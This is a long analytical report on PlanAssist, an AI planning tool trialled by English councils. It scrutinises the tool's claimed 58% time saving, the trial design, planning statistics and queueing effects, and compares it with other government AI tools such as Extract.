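The standard won't remove the need to read drawings. Its first version covers the data on the current forms for the most common types of application, and the data that councils must publish. The depth of an extension and its distance from a neighbour's window are normally on the plans, so a scale could still be misread, as in the invented case. The standard also can't fix an old conservation-area map.

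If councils recorded PlanAssist's recommendation next to the officer's decision in the same format, researchers could compare the two across thousands of cases and see where they differ. This could make the tool easier to judge, but MHCLG Digital does not mention any plan to include such a record.

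## The three-council pilot and the 58% figure

The 58% figure comes from the alpha trial that began in Barnet, Camden and Dorset in May 2026. MHCLG wanted to know whether the tool "genuinely delivers value for planning officers", and the developers were to keep changing it in response to officers' feedback, as is normal in an alpha. The time saved could therefore differ between versions. A saving measured on the last version would be a reasonable guide to what the next councils will get. An average over the whole trial would probably understate it, because it would include the early versions.

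### What is public about the trial

To judge a time saving, an outsider needs to know how many officers took part, how many applications they assessed, which tasks were timed and by whom, and what the times were compared with. MHCLG's June account of the trial gives none of these details. It came too early to report results, but it could have described the design. Later press reports don't supply the details either. Osley's (2026) Camden New Journal article, *AI planning tool had 'personality' bent on rejecting applications*, gives the percentage without a sample size or a baseline. So does Blake, who adds that nobody has independently verified the figure's source or scope. The tender's minimum capacity of 100 officers doesn't establish the sample size, because far fewer may have tested the tool.

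None of these accounts mentions anyone scoring the quality of the work. Time savings mean little without that check, because an officer who accepted PlanAssist's draft unread on a six-hour case would record a saving of nearly 100%.

The trial's length is uncertain too. DSIT planned a three-month trial, which would have ended in early August, but an archived copy of *Building better planning* from September still lists the tool as being in alpha. Either the trial overran or nobody had updated the page.

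MHCLG did share one early finding. Officers who had started testing the tool told the ministry that they valued it for job satisfaction as much as for efficiency. This is encouraging, but these were first impressions, and the ministry chose which ones to pass on.

A transparency record for PlanAssist could supply much of the missing detail. Public bodies publish these records for some of their algorithmic tools, and one of them, *Leeds City Council*, covers a similar planning tool called Xylo Core. It describes a three-month pilot that starts with about ten officers working on householder applications, and a log of what the tool supplied and what the officer kept. The same details for PlanAssist would show how many officers the 58% figure is based on.

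### What fell by 58%

Google DeepMind and the government have described the result differently. Larter and Thacker write that assessment times fell by "up to 58% across local authorities". Osley reports that the government said the tool had cut officers' time on key tasks by 58%. *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), a guide for applicants by the architecture firm Urbanist Architecture, paraphrases Google as describing a reduction in the average time officers spend on householder assessment tasks. Some press coverage is looser. GadgetBond dropped the "up to", and the title of Blake's article describes PlanAssist as cutting "UK Planning Time by 58%".

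"Up to" indicates a maximum, but it could be the maximum for a council, an officer, a task or a single application. A maximum over single applications would be nearly worthless, since one easy application, such as one for a garage, could produce it. A maximum over councils is more informative but can still be far from typical. If the three councils saved 58%, 40% and 25% (invented figures), the result could be reported as "up to 58%" even though the mean would be 41%.

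A percentage saving on key tasks also differs from the saving on the whole job. Suppose an officer spends six hours on an application, with three and a half on tasks PlanAssist helps with, such as looking up policies and drafting, and the rest on the site visit, phone calls and negotiation. A 41% saving on three and a half hours is about 1.4 hours, or 24% of the six. If the officer also spends half an hour checking the tool's output, and the timings leave that out, the real saving is about 16%.

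| One invented trial, reported in four ways | Saving |
|---|---|
| Best council, key tasks | 58% |
| Mean of three councils, key tasks | 41% |
| Mean of three councils, whole application | 24% |
| The same, after half an hour of uncounted checking | 16% |

The difference matters a lot for staffing. If an officer's total work per application falls by 58%, they can assess 2.4 times as many applications in the same hours (1 / 0.42), but only 1.2 times as many if it falls by 16%.

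An "average" saving could mean the average of the percentages saved on each case, or the percentage saved on total time. If the tool cuts a simple case from 60 minutes to 24 and a difficult one from ten hours to eight, the savings are 60% and 20%, which average 40%. But the officer's total time falls from 11 hours to 8.4, a saving of 24%, and this is the figure a council needs to plan its staffing.

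The published wordings could all be true at once. For example, average officer time on key tasks may have fallen by 58% at the council that saved the most time. Or 58% may be the average for all three councils, and Google DeepMind may have added "up to" out of caution. The wordings alone don't show which explanation is right, and if 58% is one council's result, the average for all three could be much lower.

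Three councils are also very few to generalise from. In the invented example, the savings have a standard deviation of 16.5 percentage points. If the three were a random sample of English councils, the 95% confidence interval for the national average would run from about zero to 82% (the mean plus or minus 4.3 × 16.5 / √3, where 4.3 is the multiplier for a sample of three). This is a crude calculation, and the real councils' savings may have varied much less. But the real councils also volunteered, and a confidence interval does not correct for that kind of selection.

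### Camden's reply, and the position in Barnet and Dorset

Camden answered a Freedom of Information request about the trial in October 2026, and Osley reported the reply in November. The council's officers had not used the tool on any live Camden planning applications, but Camden had given the developers roughly 100 householder cases it had recently decided, "to aid development of the tool". It expected to use PlanAssist on live applications in a later beta phase but had not set a date.

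Camden was one of only three councils in the trial, but when it replied, PlanAssist had not helped its officers decide any live applications. Any saving measured there must have come from other work, most likely on past cases. It is also unclear whether Camden's officers ran the tool on the 100 applications or the council only handed over the files.

Alpha tests often avoid live cases, which is sensible for a planning tool because a prototype that misreads a drawing does no harm if the council made its decision months ago. But live testing at this scale is possible. MHCLG Digital's *The planning technology projects changing the planning system* (2026) describes three months of testing the Leeds tool on live applications.

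It is unclear whether officers in Barnet and Dorset used PlanAssist on live applications. *Dorset Council testing AI planning tool* (Moore, 2026), published on local radio's website in June, reported that Dorset was helping to test the prototype. In the same week, *Google Cloud Summit* (Saran, 2026) quoted an executive director at Barnet who said the tool "has the potential" to save officers time, not that it had done so. Barnet Council's *AI in Planning* shows that a planning agent asked the council in December 2025 how it would use AI on applications and whether it would tell applicants, but this was five months before the trial began.

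Claims that councils have "deployed" PlanAssist therefore need some unpacking. The word could cover any of these:

- The council has supplied old applications to the developers.
- Officers have run the tool on old applications.
- Officers run it on live applications but write their own reports without looking at its output, which engineers call shadow mode.
- Officers use its drafts when they decide live applications.

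Only the last of these can change anything for a homeowner. Camden had not reached it by October. Yet the following month the London Assembly, which scrutinises the capital's mayor, titled a press release on its inquiry into AI in planning *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026). Urbanist Architecture rightly warns that a council's inclusion in the programme doesn't mean it uses the tool on every eligible case. Barnet's position may become clearer, as the Assembly's planning committee was due to question its planners in late November, according to Osley.

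### Testing on applications that councils have already decided

A test on decided cases can measure officer time well if the testers design it carefully. The easiest method is to ask officers how long a case would normally take and how long it took with the tool, but the result then depends on their memory and probably on how much they like the tool.

Timing the same officer on the same case twice can overstate the saving, because the officer remembers the case. Suppose the first assessment takes three hours without PlanAssist and the second takes an hour and a half with it, an apparent saving of 50%. If a second assessment without the tool would have taken two hours, because the officer had already noticed an awkward window, PlanAssist saved only 25%.

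A fairer test would divide 40 decided cases at random into two sets, A and B. Half the officers would use PlanAssist on set A and work as usual on set B, and the others would do the reverse. No officer would see a case twice, and an unusually fast officer or easy set would affect the results both with and without PlanAssist.

Even then, an old case is easier than a new one. The file holds the final drawings and every comment, whereas the officer on a live case starts with the first drawings and gets the comments over several weeks. Urbanist Architecture gives the example of an upper-floor window that the architect removes in a later version. If the tool keeps using the earlier drawing, it will assess overlooking from a window that is no longer proposed. A test that supplies only the final drawings can't reveal this error. It also leaves out the time an officer would spend rerunning the tool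 and rereading the draft after each change.

Testers can also compare the tool's recommendations with the decisions that officers actually made. This is useful, but councils approve most householder applications, so a high score can be misleading unless testers report agreement on refusals separately. If officers approved 90 of 100 past cases, a tool that always recommended approval would agree with them 90% of the time. A tool that agreed 93% of the time could still have recommended approval for seven of the ten applications that officers refused.

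The past decision isn't always right either. Testers could account for this by having a second officer decide each case without seeing the original outcome. If the two officers agree on 88% of cases, a tool that matches the original decision about as often performs roughly as well as a colleague, provided it also does as well as a colleague on the refusals.

PlanAssist may also have access to the answers during a test, because councils publish their officers' reports and decisions. It might find the original report when it searches for precedents, or Gemini might have been trained on it. Testers can block the search, but they can't easily remove what Gemini learned from the report. Another problem is that new national policies took effect on 17 August. If Camden supplied its cases over the summer, its officers had probably decided most of them before then. A fair test would have to give the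 tool the old policies, so a good score would be weaker evidence of how well it handles the new ones.

A test on applications that councils have already decided can't show whether PlanAssist shortens applicants' waits, which depend on much besides officer hours. It also can't show whether applicants send better drawings when they get faster feedback, or whether neighbours feel that anyone read their letters. It produces no new refusals for applicants to appeal against, so it can't show how AI-assisted decisions fare before an inspector.

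Officers may also read a draft differently when they know the case was decided months ago. They may skim it because nothing will be built as a result, or read it more closely than usual because the tool's developers are interested in the answer. Neither is a good guide to how they will read a draft with 40 live cases waiting.

### How much 100 cases can prove

Camden supplied its 100 applications for use in developing the tool, so they are a poor test of the finished version. Developers run a prototype on sample cases, look at what went wrong and change the instructions or the search until those cases come out right. Some changes fix a general fault, but others fix only a problem specific to one example, such as an error caused by an oddly worded paragraph in Camden's design guidance.

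Suppose the first version makes a serious error in 20 of the 100 cases, and the developers fix all 20. A rerun on the same cases then shows no errors. But if half of the fixes work only for those applications, the tool would still make a serious error in about ten of the next 100. Testing on the same cases can also overstate time savings, because officers have fewer mistakes to correct on cases the developers have already worked through.

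The standard remedy is to hold some cases back for the final test. For example, the developers might work with 70 applications and not see the other 30 until then. The competition did this on a small scale, with three unseen cases. It is not clear from Osley's report of the reply whether the project team held back any of Camden's applications.

Even if the tool made no serious errors on 100 completely fresh cases, its true error rate could still be worrying. If it makes a serious error in a share *p* of applications, the chance of seeing none in 100 randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. With *p* at 3%, that chance is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score on 100 cases would therefore rule out error rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. More generally, if there are no serious errors in *n* cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, which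 is known as the rule of three.

Nationally, 3% of householder applications would be thousands of cases a year. SOCOTEC Building Control's *AI tools will "Slash planning decision times"* (2026) repeats the government's figure of around 350,000 planning applications a year. If 69% of them were householder applications, as the government says, there would be roughly 240,000, and 3% of those would be about 7,000. The true number is lower because the 69% also covers other minor types. With 170,000 householder applications, 3% would be about 5,000.

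The figures of 5,000 and 7,000 are upper limits on how many faulty drafts could reach officers after a test that found no errors. There would be fewer wrong decisions, because officers would catch some of the errors, perhaps most of them. If the tool made no errors in 1,000 fresh cases, the limit would fall to 0.3%, or about 700 drafts a year on the government's figures. Fifteen councils should be able to supply that many cases.

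### Measuring the effect on live applications

The beta is the first real chance to measure how PlanAssist affects live casework. Urbanist Architecture reports that, according to Google DeepMind, the plan is for the beta to run for 12 months on live applications, with twelve new councils joining in three cohorts: Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster. They are much more varied than the original three and include several large cities outside London. If savings varied between councils as much as in the invented example, having fifteen councils instead of three would narrow the 95% interval from plus or minus 41 percentage points to about plus or minus nine.

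Because councils join in cohorts, those still waiting can serve as a comparison when measuring PlanAssist's effect. A simple before-and-after study would be unreliable this year. The National Scheme of Delegation took effect at the end of October, and Osley reports that planning fees rise in December, which may have led some homeowners to apply early. Either change could alter waiting times in every council, whether or not it uses AI.

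Suppose the average wait falls from 56 days to 47 in the first cohort after it gets the tool, and from 55 to 52 in the councils that don't have it yet. The first cohort improved by nine days, but three of those probably came from something that affected everyone, so the estimated effect of PlanAssist is six days. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It is most convincing if a lottery decides which councils go first. If the best-prepared councils go first, they might have improved faster even without the tool.

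Officer time needs a different comparison. Within each council, software could assign new householder applications at random, half to officers using PlanAssist and half to the usual process, and officers would log all their hours, including time spent checking the tool. Waiting times are better measured by comparing whole councils, because when PlanAssist saves an officer time, the officer can start the next case sooner whether or not that case uses the tool. Both groups of applications would then move faster, and the difference between them would understate the benefit.

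Calendar time is easy to collect because councils publish the dates. The Local Government Association's *Milton Keynes City Council and Valon*, which covers a pilot of another tool, uses the public planning register to report the days from receipt to validation and from validation to decision. It also reports officers' own estimates of time saved. The beta could do the same for all fifteen councils with little effort.

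Measuring quality would take more work. Experienced planners from other councils could score a random sample of officer reports, without being told which began as AI drafts, and look for missed constraints, wrong measurements and unanswered objections. Appeals are a useful second check, but they are slow, and only refused applicants can appeal, so a tool that recommended approval too often could still have excellent appeal statistics.

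MHCLG has made any wider rollout depend on the evidence, but neither its June account nor Osley's report of the October announcement mentions a comparison group. The ministry could still add one cheaply, since some councils will be waiting for PlanAssist anyway. Those councils would have to start logging officer hours before the tool arrives, because nobody can time the old way of working once officers have stopped using it.

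## Official statistics and surveys on why decisions take weeks

The government hopes PlanAssist will cut the average householder case from eight weeks to four. Whether it can depends on how much of the eight weeks an application spends in an officer's queue. The national statistics don't measure this directly, but they show how often councils miss the deadline and how many cases they handle, and several surveys cover how short-staffed councils are.

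### How many decisions come within eight weeks

Councils in England decided 151,900 householder applications in the year to March 2026, according to the UK government's planning statistics. They granted 90% of them and decided 93% within eight weeks or the agreed time, so by this measure few decisions were late.

But the 93% includes every case in which the applicant agreed to a later date and the council met it. The release counts these cases separately only for the wider "other" category, not for householder applications alone. Householder cases make up about 71% of that category, if it still accounts for 69% of all applications, as DSIT reported. In January to March 2026, councils decided 56% of "other" applications within the statutory eight weeks and another 34% by a later date agreed with the applicant, so 90% counted as on time. The householder figures are probably a little better,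 since councils decide slightly more of these cases on time.

At most 44% of "other" decisions took longer than eight weeks. The 56% recorded as decided within eight weeks seems to leave out every application where the applicant agreed to a later date, including any that the council then decided early. The figures for major schemes fit this reading. Councils had no such agreement for 23% of them and decided 81% of those within the deadline, which gives the published 19% (0.23 × 0.81). The true share for "other" decisions is probably not far below 44%, because few applicants would agree to a later date unless the council expected to need it.

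Councils have a reason to ask for extensions. If a council decides fewer than 70% of its non-major applications within the statutory or agreed time, ministers can designate it as underperforming, and applicants can then apply to the Planning Inspectorate instead. An extension protects the council's record whether a redesign or a backlog caused the delay, and the statistics don't distinguish between the two. PlanAssist could help with backlogs but would do much less about delays caused by redesigns.

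The release also gives no average wait, so it can't confirm the eight weeks that ministers use as their starting point. At least 56% of "other" decisions came within eight weeks, so the median was eight weeks or less, though a minority of very slow cases could push the mean well above that. The release also doesn't count decisions made within four weeks. A council could cut its typical wait from seven weeks to four without changing these figures, so the government will need each application's actual dates to know whether it has met its target.

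Excluding outliers, the share of "other" applications that councils decided by the statutory deadline ranged from 11% to 96%. The eight-week deadline and the comment period are the same everywhere, so neither can explain that range. Differences in staffing, local habits about extensions and the difficulty of cases probably all contribute. PlanAssist may do little to shorten waits at a council that decides 96% of these applications on time, but it could help a lot at one that decides 11% on time if the problem is a shortage of officer hours.

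### Application counts and officers' workload

Sources give different national totals for planning applications. Councils received 315,900 in the year to March 2026, 5% fewer than the year before, so the previous year's total was roughly 332,500. A third figure, 326,200, lies between the two and is probably from the same series, for a year ending in late 2025. The government's "around 350,000" looks like an older total, because numbers have fallen steeply since a peak in 2021.

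Figures of over 500,000 must include something else, most likely other requests that councils process, such as tree works, certificates that a project is lawful, and sign-offs of planning conditions. Prior approvals can't account for the difference, because councils reported only 5,200 of them in the first quarter of 2026.

The relevant figure for PlanAssist is the 151,900 householder decisions, fewer than the government's percentages imply. At the 3% error rate used earlier, that would be around 4,600 faulty drafts a year instead of 5,000 to 7,000.

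The same figures cast doubt on the claim that householder cases take up 70% of officers' workload. Householder applications were 51% of decisions in the year to March 2026. The 70% figure again appears to cover the whole "other" category, not just householder applications. A share of decisions also does not measure workload, because an extension and a housing estate each count as one application.

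Householder cases are 51% of decisions, so they could be 70% of the work only if each took 2.2 times as long as the average of all the others. It is much more likely that the other applications take longer. If they take twice as long on average (an assumption), householder cases are about 34% of the time officers spend on applications. Their share of the whole job is lower still, because planning departments also handle appeals, enforcement and local plans.

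A department would therefore save far less than 58% of its application hours. Suppose the timed tasks are half of an officer's work on a householder case. A 58% cut in those tasks then saves 29% of the work on the case. If householder cases are 34% of application work, the department saves about 10% of its application hours, which would still be well worth having if the tool works.

### From officers' hours to a shorter wait

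A small saving in hours can still shorten a queue dramatically. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a case spends with a team, including the work itself, is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the team can finish in a week and λ is the number that arrive. With nine cases arriving and capacity for ten, the average is one week. If capacity rises to twelve, it falls to a third of a week. A 20% increase in capacity cuts the time by two-thirds because the team's spare capacity triples, from one case a week to three.

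To handle twelve cases instead of ten, the team has to cut the time per case by a sixth. The 29% saving would raise capacity to about fourteen. Even the 16% saving in the most pessimistic version of the invented trial above would bring it just short of twelve.

In the model, cases arrive at random, their lengths vary a lot and the team keeps the time it saves. The model covers only the officers' part of the wait. The next table applies it to three invented councils that each take eight weeks to decide a householder case. Capacity rises from ten to twelve cases a week in all three, and each council's arrival rate is set to produce its starting queue. For simplicity, the stages don't overlap.

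| Invented council | Comment period | Waiting for consultees or new drawings | Officers' queue before | Officers' queue after | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of officers | 3 weeks | None | 5 weeks | 0.5 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| Mixed | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 0.4 weeks | 5.4 weeks |
| Held up by others | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 1 week | 0.3 weeks | 7.3 weeks |

Only the first council reaches the government's four weeks. Using the full 29% saving instead would take just another day or two off each total. So halving the wait is possible only where officers' queues cause nearly all the delay beyond the comment period.

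In practice the stages overlap, which makes the gain smaller. If an application sits in a queue for its first two weeks while neighbours are still commenting, reaching it sooner doesn't bring the decision forward, because the officer would finish the draft earlier but still have to wait for the comments.

Once the queue has nearly gone, processing cases faster saves little time, and the 21-day comment period then prevents the near-instant decisions MHCLG is aiming for. In the original example, doubling capacity again, from twelve to twenty-four cases a week, would save less than two days.

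The queue also shrinks when fewer people apply. Householder submissions in July 2026 were 8% lower than a year earlier, according to Planning Portal's *Market insight report* (2026). In the original example, an 8% drop in arrivals would cut the average time from a week to about four days without AI. A council that started using PlanAssist during such a fall could easily credit the tool with the improvement.

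Recent national figures don't show decisions speeding up as applications fall. Councils received 10% fewer applications in January to March 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025, while the share of "other" cases decided within the statutory eight weeks fell by two percentage points. If queues were the main problem and capacity had stayed the same, that share should have risen. Queues could still be the main problem, however. Many of the decisions were on applications from the previous quarter, and clearing old cases temporarily lowers the share decided on time. Capacity may also have fallen, since councils made 4% fewer decisions. The figures are therefore weak evidence against the idea that queues explain most of the delay.

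Councils could use Little's law to work out how much of the average wait comes from their own queue. Under this law, the average wait in weeks equals the number of open cases divided by the number arriving each week, so a council with 80 open householder cases and ten arriving a week has an average wait of eight weeks. The council would also need to count how many of the 80 were ready for an officer to work on. If 50 were ready, the queue would account for five of the eight weeks, and if ten were ready, it would account for one.

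Nationally, this calculation is possible only for all application types together. Councils had about 111,000 applications open on average during the first quarter of 2026 (the midpoint of the opening and closing figures) and received roughly 6,100 a week over the year, which gives an average of about 18 weeks per application. Major schemes and dormant files raise this average, so it is a poor estimate for home extensions.

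### Are councils short of planners?

Most of the available surveys suggest that council planning departments are short of staff, although several come from organisations with an interest in the answer. *Planning staff shortages threaten 1.5 million homes target, warns union* (Eichler, 2026) reported in June that one in ten council planning posts in England is vacant, according to research by the public-service union UNISON.

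The Home Builders Federation (HBF), the housebuilders' trade body, found a larger gap in *Planning on Empty* (2026), which uses Freedom of Information requests to councils in England and Wales about staffing in 2025/26. It found that 90% of authorities were below full staffing and that departments had, on average, 80% of the staff they need. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a department can need more planners than it has posts for.

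Eichler (2026) reported in *Resource shortages blamed for planning delays* that 69% of respondents to a survey by the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis named resource constraints in planning authorities as the main cause of delay. AtkinsRéalis was one of the finalists that lost the PlanAssist contract to Google. The survey measures what respondents believe, and an applicant may not know whether a file is waiting for an officer or for the highway authority.

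The government's surveys are the best guide to the trend. In the first, in 2023, only 118 of 327 planning departments (36%) replied, and 91% of those reported some difficulty with recruitment, according to MHCLG. The results could be biased in either direction, because the most stretched departments may have had no time to answer or may have been the most motivated to do so.

MHCLG's *Local Authority Planning Capacity and Capability Survey 2025* found that 79% of authorities had difficulty recruiting. This looks like an improvement, though part of the change could be due to a different mix of respondents. The survey also found skills gaps in 93% of authorities, with digital planning among the main ones. Only 48% felt prepared for planning reform.

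The latest round, MHCLG's *Planning Skills and Capacity Survey 2026* (2026), came out on 25 November. Departments reported being larger on average than before and having somewhat less trouble keeping staff, but recruitment problems remained widespread. Shortages were worst in senior and specialist roles, and departments were more prepared for some reforms than for others. The larger average size doesn't necessarily mean that England has more planners, because council mergers also increase it.

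According to MHCLG's (2026) privacy notice to councils, the 2026 survey closed on 15 April. This was about three weeks before the PlanAssist trials began, so the answers on skills and preparedness can't reflect any experience of using the tool. The digital skills gap found in 2025 matters for PlanAssist because an officer who doesn't understand how the tool fails will either check everything, which uses up the time saved, or check too little.

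HBF's staffing gap also suggests how much PlanAssist could help. If a department has 80% of the staff it needs and a tool saves 10% of the hours spent on each application, the department could do as much application work as one with 89% of the staff it needs (0.80 / 0.90). That would close a little under half of the gap for this part of its work.

### Freed time and the 1.5 million homes

The government has promised 1.5 million new homes in England during this Parliament, and supporters of PlanAssist connect the tool to that goal. Larter and Thacker titled their June post *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*. Householder applications, such as those for extensions, add no homes, so any effect on housebuilding has to come from officers spending less time on them and more on housing schemes.

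If a householder case takes six hours, as in the earlier examples, and PlanAssist saves 29% of that time, it would free about 264,000 hours a year across 151,900 cases. At 1,500 working hours a year per officer, that is about 176 full-time officers across England, or roughly half an officer for each planning authority. Councils decided 37,200 residential applications in the year to March 2026, so the freed time would come to about seven hours per residential application.

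Some evidence suggests that housing schemes could benefit from the help. Developers submitted detailed applications for 303,000 homes in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. But Traviss (2026), in *Planning permission for new homes reach record low, HBF report finds*, reported in September that the number of new homes receiving permission had fallen by 21% in a quarter. Slow planning departments or weaker proposals could produce that pattern. HBF's figure is difficult to compare with an official one because in June the government withheld its latest count of homes permitted while it checked the data.

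However, an officer who handles extensions can't necessarily speed up an application for a housing estate. The 2025 survey found particular skills gaps in developer contributions (what a builder pays towards roads, schools or affordable homes), viability (whether the scheme still makes money after those payments) and ecology. These skills are central to large housing applications but rarely matter for a rear extension. Time saved on extensions helps most in councils where experienced officers work on both, and less where junior staff handle the extensions and a single overstretched ecologist delays the large applications.

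Permission is also only one of the obstacles to building. Developers sought permission for 412,130 homes in the year to June 2026, while builders started 124,860 in 2025, according to Planning Portal's *Planning news* (2026). The more than three-to-one ratio exaggerates the gap, because the periods differ and a site can appear in both an outline and a detailed application. Even so, many homes are held up for reasons outside planning officers' control. The same bulletin links to press coverage of water shortages that threaten housing targets and of the worst conditions for housebuilders since the financial crisis.

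The two promises made for PlanAssist, shorter waits for homeowners and more officer time for housing schemes, conflict because the same hour can't go to both. The queue in the earlier example shrinks only if the householder team keeps its extra capacity. If the council moves the freed officers to housing schemes, the team is back to ten cases a week and homeowners wait as long as before. A council could split the gain, which might be sensible because the first bit of spare capacity shortens a queue the most.

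None of these figures links householder casework to homes built. The fifteen councils could start to fill that gap by recording how they use the hours saved and checking whether their decisions on housing schemes speed up more than those of similar councils without the tool.

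## Trials of other AI tools in planning and government offices

The government has published far more about some of its other AI tools than about PlanAssist. Trials of those tools show how much early time savings can shrink when measured across the whole job. The closest comparison is Extract, which also runs on Gemini, serves the same planning departments and produces a draft for an officer to correct.

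### How Extract turns an old map into data

An officer uploads a scan of an old planning document, and Extract reads the text, including handwriting, and finds the map. *UK government harnesses Gemini to support faster planning decisions* (Larter, 2025) describes the harder steps of placing the map and finding the boundary. Gemini looks for addresses, road junctions and landmarks to place the map, and a second model lines up features that appear on both the old map and a modern one. Gemini also identifies which marking shows the boundary, such as a red line around a row of terraced houses, and image software traces its shape. Extract then converts the shape to geographic coordinates, and the officer checks the result against the original.

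Extract handles conservation areas, Article 4 directions and tree preservation orders. Thirty-four planning authorities took part in research and testing, according to MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026), and every council in England has had access since 4 June 2026.

i.AI's *Extract evaluation* (2026) contains the kind of error rates that PlanAssist's makers have not published. i.AI ran Extract on 413 documents that councils had already digitised and compared the results. A draft boundary counted as good if it overlapped the council's version by at least 80% (the area the two shapes share, divided by the area they cover together). On that test, i.AI expects good drafts for 81–89% of conservation areas but only 40–58% of Article 4 directions, which tend to have older maps with fewer landmarks.

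For tree preservation orders, the expected rate is 58–72%, on a looser test. At least 80% of the trees and zones had to be roughly in the right place, which for a single tree meant within ten metres. Ten metres is wider than many back gardens, so a draft rated "good" can show a protected tree in the wrong garden.

Small samples can miss these problems. A Stoke-on-Trent officer told MHCLG that Extract was "100% accurate" on the council's own small sample. But one of the failures in i.AI's evaluation was a Stoke tree preservation order whose map had no road names or addresses for Extract to match.

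The same document can also produce different drafts on different runs. When i.AI ran the test set three times, 64% of documents gave a good draft every time, 22% gave a poor one every time, and the quality varied for the other 14%. PlanAssist could have the same problem. Testers could check by running each application several times and counting how often the recommendation changes.

Extract was more accurate than the existing manual records on one measure, the date the council made a tree preservation order. Where the order stated this date, Extract recorded it correctly in 93% of cases, compared with 66% for the manual records. Most of the failures in the manual records were blank fields.

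### The 255 hours and the 250,000 hours

Larter's post quotes the government as saying that Extract takes 40 seconds to do what takes an officer up to two hours. By 2026 the figure for Extract was two minutes. Both claims compare the software's running time with the time an officer spends on the slowest documents. i.AI assumed that most documents take around 40 minutes by hand and found that checking and correcting a good draft takes 5 to 20 minutes.

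i.AI's estimate for a whole council is more useful. It expects a council with about 600 documents to need 260 hours to digitise them with Extract and 515 hours without, or 26 minutes per document instead of 52. The saving is about half, where two minutes against two hours would suggest 98%. An earlier estimate falls between the two. Boring Magic's *Leading AI product innovation on planning.data.gov.uk* (2026), by the team that led Extract's alpha, says early results pointed to under fifteen minutes for a task of one to two hours.

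i.AI has low confidence in its own estimate, because it watched only a small number of users under test conditions. It assumed that a poor draft saves no time at all, which probably makes the estimate too low. But it also assumed that documents councils have already digitised are typical of the rest, and the ones still in filing cabinets may well be harder.

The UK government says Extract will save the average council 255 hours, the difference between 515 and 260. Across 317 planning authorities, that is about 81,000 hours, or 89,000 using i.AI's count of 348 authorities. Ministers cite a much larger figure, the 250,000 hours a year that officers spend manually checking old documents. In June 2025 the government said Extract would "power new types of planning software" to cut those hours. A year later it said in a press release that Extract itself would "slash" them.

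These figures measure different work. A council saves the 255 hours once, when it digitises its backlog. The 250,000 hours recur every year, or about 43 minutes for each of the government's 350,000 applications. Digitising every relevant document in England by hand would take about 179,000 hours (515 × 348), so the annual figure can't be the time needed to digitise them. Faster look-ups could eventually save more time than the digitising does, but i.AI's evaluation didn't measure them. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *Is new AI tool the secret ingredient for ending planning delays*, doubts that Extract will "slash planning delays" on its own.

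The remaining backlog is also smaller than 600 documents per council. Councils have already published 20–25% of these records on the national data platform, including 86–88% of conservation areas, the type Extract handles best. Digital Land's *Meetings and partings*, a note from the team's early work, adds that some authorities don't need to convert any documents, because they already have the data in another format.

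By 17 June, 50 authorities were using Extract and had processed over 1,000 documents, mostly tree preservation orders. At i.AI's average saving of about 25 minutes per document, this saved roughly 425 hours across the country. That was a reasonable start for the first few weeks, but covered less than 1% of the unpublished records. MHCLG was also preparing a pilot for planning conditions and Section 106 agreements, the contracts that set out what a developer must provide.

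### Where the 60% and 45% come from

i.AI's project page for Extract and PlanAssist, *Building better planning*, states that modern planning software "has been shown" to reduce invalid applications by 60% and overall processing time by 45%. It names no study. The closest match is MHCLG's *Digital Planning Programme* (2024), a review of the year that covers two products. PlanX guides applicants through an online form, and the Back Office Planning System (BOPS) is where officers process what they send. Both are conventional software, so the figures are not evidence about AI.

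The review contains both percentages, but for different measures. The 60% is a fall in planning-related phone calls, while inaccuracies in applications fell by 67%. The 45% is the time saved on "household assessments", while processing times for applications fell by only 20%. If this is i.AI's source, the project page gives more than twice the review's figure for the saving in processing time. PlanAssist's 58% saving could also be smaller when measured across the whole process. If it shrank in the same proportion, from 45% to 20%, it would be about 26%.

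Some evidence links PlanX to fewer invalid applications. Slides by Parvin, from the non-profit that develops PlanX, report that 82% of applications in Lambeth were valid on first receipt, up from 33%. The invalid share fell from 67% to 18%, a 73% drop compared with i.AI's 60%. But Lambeth had more room to improve than most councils. NDX's *PlanX Digital Planning*, an entry in a government catalogue, puts the usual share of invalid submissions at 40%.

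MHCLG's review says ten authorities had tested BOPS, but it doesn't describe how they timed the work. MHCLG's *Digital planning* (2024) gives a figure of 36% for the time saved by modern planning software, and its *Open Digital Planning* (2025) gives 30% per application in some authorities.

The best-documented test began in November 2024, when Barnet, Camden, Lambeth and Medway started using PlanX, BOPS and a new public register together on live applications and comparing them with their existing systems. Open Digital Planning's *End-to-end product pilots* shows that Barnet and Medway began with selected planning agents. These agents probably submit better-prepared applications than homeowners would, which makes the new system look better. MHCLG's *A year of transforming England's planning system* (2025) reports a 40% time saving on validating and assessing householder applications, or 35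 minutes per application in Lambeth.

If the 40% applies to Lambeth, validation and assessment took about 88 minutes there before the change. A 58% cut would save 51 minutes per application, or about 129,000 hours a year across England. The earlier estimate of 264,000 hours assumed a 29% saving on a six-hour job. Lambeth's timings may leave out site visits and negotiation, but those are the parts PlanAssist is least likely to speed up.

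Barnet and Camden took part in trials of both PlanAssist and BOPS. If PlanAssist was compared with these councils' older software, some of the saving may be due to BOPS.

### Shorter waits and faster summaries

Few of these trials measured how long applicants wait, but Doncaster's did. The council used PlanX to collect requests for pre-application advice, in which a developer asks for the council's view before applying. MHCLG reports that the time from a valid request to a response fell from 50 days to 29. This is a before-and-after comparison, so a quieter year or an extra officer could explain part of the drop. The service asks for the right information at the start, so much of the gain probably came from better requests rather than faster reading.

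AI has a clear advantage in summarising public comments. Greater Cambridge, a planning service shared by two councils, worked with the University of Liverpool on a model that groups and summarises responses to consultations on planning policy. The Local Government Association's *Greater Cambridge Shared Planning* reports that the model took 16 minutes to do a summarising task that had taken officers 18.5 hours. That is a 99% reduction, but the same account puts the saving at "over 60%". A 60% saving would leave officers with about seven hours of work, and the likely explanation is that they still read every comment.

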